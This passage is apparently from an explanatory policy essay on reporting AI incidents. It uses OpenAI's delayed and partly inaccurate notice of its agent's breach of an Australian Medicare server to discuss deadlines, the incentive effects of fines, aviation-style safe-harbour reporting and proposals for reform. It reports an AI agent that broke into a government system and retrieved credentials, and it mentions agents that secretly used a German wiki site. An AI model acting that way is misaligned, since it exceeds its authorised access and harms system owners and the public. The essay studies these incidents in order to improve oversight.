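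The delay in notification mattered because the weakness stayed in a government server, where someone with worse intentions could have found it. But most of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. If OpenAI had discovered it on the same date, a 72-hour deadline would have cut the total to 57 days. If OpenAI had detected it on the day it happened, even a 15-day deadline would have cut the total to 15 days. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its staff, but this is the company's own assessment of an incident it has already studied.

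The victim had not detected the breach either. OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed it.

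### After the email arrived

OpenAI sent its notice to an email address where the public can report security problems. The email described a "security vulnerability". Services Australia staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. According to the timeline in Information Age, it took nine days for the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials to hear about the incident.

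All of this is relay delay, as defined earlier. The email would have fully satisfied a law that only requires a developer to send a report within 72 hours. For a short deadline to be useful, the government needs a contact point staffed day and night, and the developer should state in the first line of the report that an AI agent has already broken in.

The first notice was also wrong or incomplete on one point. According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. But OpenAI's statement of September 28, as reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. This matters to the people running the server because someone may need to replace those credentials at once. An early report should therefore list what the developer has not yet checked, and the developer should have to send corrections.

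Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes an incident separate from the Medicare case that OpenAI also did not disclose for weeks.

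### How heavy fines can make reports less useful

One response to late reporting is to severely punish those who fail to report. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how this can go wrong with money laundering. Banks must watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. A bank that fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering may have to pay a fine. In Takáts's model, very high fines lead banks to report transactions they don't find very suspicious, and the government can no longer tell which reports deserve investigation.

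A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose a bank thinks a transaction has probability q of being money laundering. Reporting it costs the bank c. If the bank stays silent about a real case, the fine it can expect is E, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The bank saves money by reporting when

q × E > c, or q > c / E

As the fine rises, c / E falls toward zero and the bank reports almost everything. The bank follows the same threshold rule as at the start, but with its own costs instead of society's.

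Now suppose the bank has 100 transactions that each have a 50% chance of being money laundering, 1,000 with a 3% chance and 10,000 with a 0.2% chance. Suppose also that each report costs the bank $1,000, and that the government has enough staff to investigate 100 reports, which it picks at random.

| Expected fine for silence about a real case | Reports | Share that are real | Real cases found in 100 investigations |
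|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| $100,000 | 1,100 | 7.3% | 7 |
| $1 million | 11,100 | 0.9% | 1 |

When the fine is highest, the bank reports every real case and the government finds almost none of them. The bank still knows which 100 transactions are the most suspicious, but investigators can no longer tell from its reports. If the bank honestly rated how suspicious each reported transaction was, investigators could start with the top 100 and find 50 real cases again.

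Takáts found that events in the United States fit the model. Fines rose, banks filed more reports, and prosecutions for money laundering fell. This evidence is only suggestive, because prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He recommended lower fines, along with a fee for each report to make banks think before filing. His argument does not support eliminating fines, because a bank that faces no penalty has little reason to monitor its customers.

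AI developers are far from the bottom row of that table. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and applies it only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one unreported incident is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The narrow definition also leaves developers little to report. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, and a regulator could easily read that many reports. The risk would become real if a law required developers to forward every alert from monitors that check millions of sessions.

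### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has had the opposite problem, with people keeping quiet about mistakes because they could lose their jobs for reporting them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it within their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

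The FAA soon started a program for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for it, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

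*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that the FAA now has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers. It also cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft get reported. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic organization staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

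The 91% figure shows that nearly complete reporting is possible. It is weaker evidence that legal protection produces such reporting, because a pilot has little reason to hide that the plane hit a bird. Counts from the protected programs don't establish this either, since a rise in voluntary reports can mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them.

Takáts's banks report too much because they face a penalty for silence. Pilots without protection report too little because they face a penalty for the event they would be reporting. An AI developer may face both. Let P be the penalty for the incident itself, F the extra fine for hiding it, c the cost of reporting and d the chance that the authorities would otherwise find out. A company that thinks only about money reports when

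c + P < d × (P + F)

Suppose P is $10 million, c is $10,000 and d is 5%. The fine for hiding the incident would have to exceed about $190 million before reporting became cheaper than silence. But if the government waives P for companies that report on time, the cost of reporting falls to $10,000, while the expected cost of silence is $550,000 even with F at only $1 million. When outsiders seldom detect incidents, as in the Medicare case, protecting prompt reporters can therefore encourage reporting more than a very large fine would.

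The Australian government seems to have chosen something like this. In November, it accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans to create an AI safety regulator, which could impose significant penalties on companies that don't notify the government "rapidly". Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that companies that notify on time can expect some protection from penalties. The government has not yet set the deadline, and the bill will not reach parliament until 2027.

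Victims may object to this protection because they may want the company punished. Wei and Heim found that few systems are designed both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, since the two aims call for opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each aim. A developer could then report near misses confidentially to a body that doesn't impose fines, while victims and the public could complain to a regulator that does. The developer would still need to notify the owner of a hacked computer directly, because the owner needs to know which computer was hacked and how the agent got in.

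### Proposals for better incident reports

Grading incidents by severity would reduce both kinds of error. Serious incidents that fall short of SB 53's definition would still produce a report, and trivial ones would not take up investigators' time. EU rules for financial companies already work this way. According to Gomez and colleagues, the rules judge whether a computer failure is major by measures such as whether it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. Companies must also count failures with the same cause together. This matters for AI agents because a series of small break-ins at different organizations may come from one fault in one model.

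Gomez and colleagues designed a grading system for AI incidents with eight criteria and applied it to ten incidents. They rated five as needing an international response and two as worth an alert, and discarded three. The discarded incidents included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a failure to pass on a credible warning. The discards aren't necessarily mistakes, since some of these incidents may not have needed an international response. But all ten incidents were notable enough to document, so the test provides no evidence about how many minor incidents the system would wrongly escalate. No government has yet tried the system.

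An early notice followed by a full report would reduce delay, OpenAI's main failure after August 12. Existing rules partly provide for this. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and SB 53 lets developers amend theirs. The EU code requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Early notices will include more false alarms and errors, like the one about credentials, but a false alarm at this stage takes the recipient only a few hours to check. Developers should be able to withdraw a notice without penalty.

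Shared definitions would help regulators combine reports from several companies and make it harder for a developer to choose a milder description. OpenAI's email called the Medicare breach a "security vulnerability", which is how an outside researcher would describe a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. Banking regulators agreed on standard categories of loss, and Gomez and colleagues argue that this made it possible to notice abnormal changes. They want the same for harms that build up gradually, such as chatbots' effects on users' mental health, where there is no single event to report. But a shared definition that is too narrow would make every developer miss the same incidents.

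Channels that let employees bypass the first reviewer would reduce misses. SB 53 already requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. An officer accused in a report does not receive it. Employees can also report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate.

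The California protections have two large gaps. They cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law that created the protections. An engineer who thought OpenAI should have told Australia about the Medicare breach in August would probably have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The attorney general must publish a first summary of employee reports by January 2027. There will be little evidence about how well the channel works until several years of summaries exist.

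Outside investigators can correct an assessment that everyone inside the company shares, because they don't depend on its success and can compare its records with the victim's. Aviation has used outside investigators for decades, and international rules require countries to investigate serious near misses as well as crashes, without assigning blame. For AI, METR and Redwood Research have examined some of OpenAI's incidents and monitoring, but with the company's permission and for a limited time. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this.

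Investigators who wait for reports never hear about an alert that the first reviewer dismissed, and such an alert doesn't trigger a reporting deadline either. To find these cases, investigators would need a law that gave them access to dismissed alerts, so that they could audit a sample as described earlier. Neither SB 53 nor Article 73 requires this. Such access would be the most direct way to reduce the first reviewer's control over what the government learns, and a company could not avoid an audit by deciding that it had discovered nothing.
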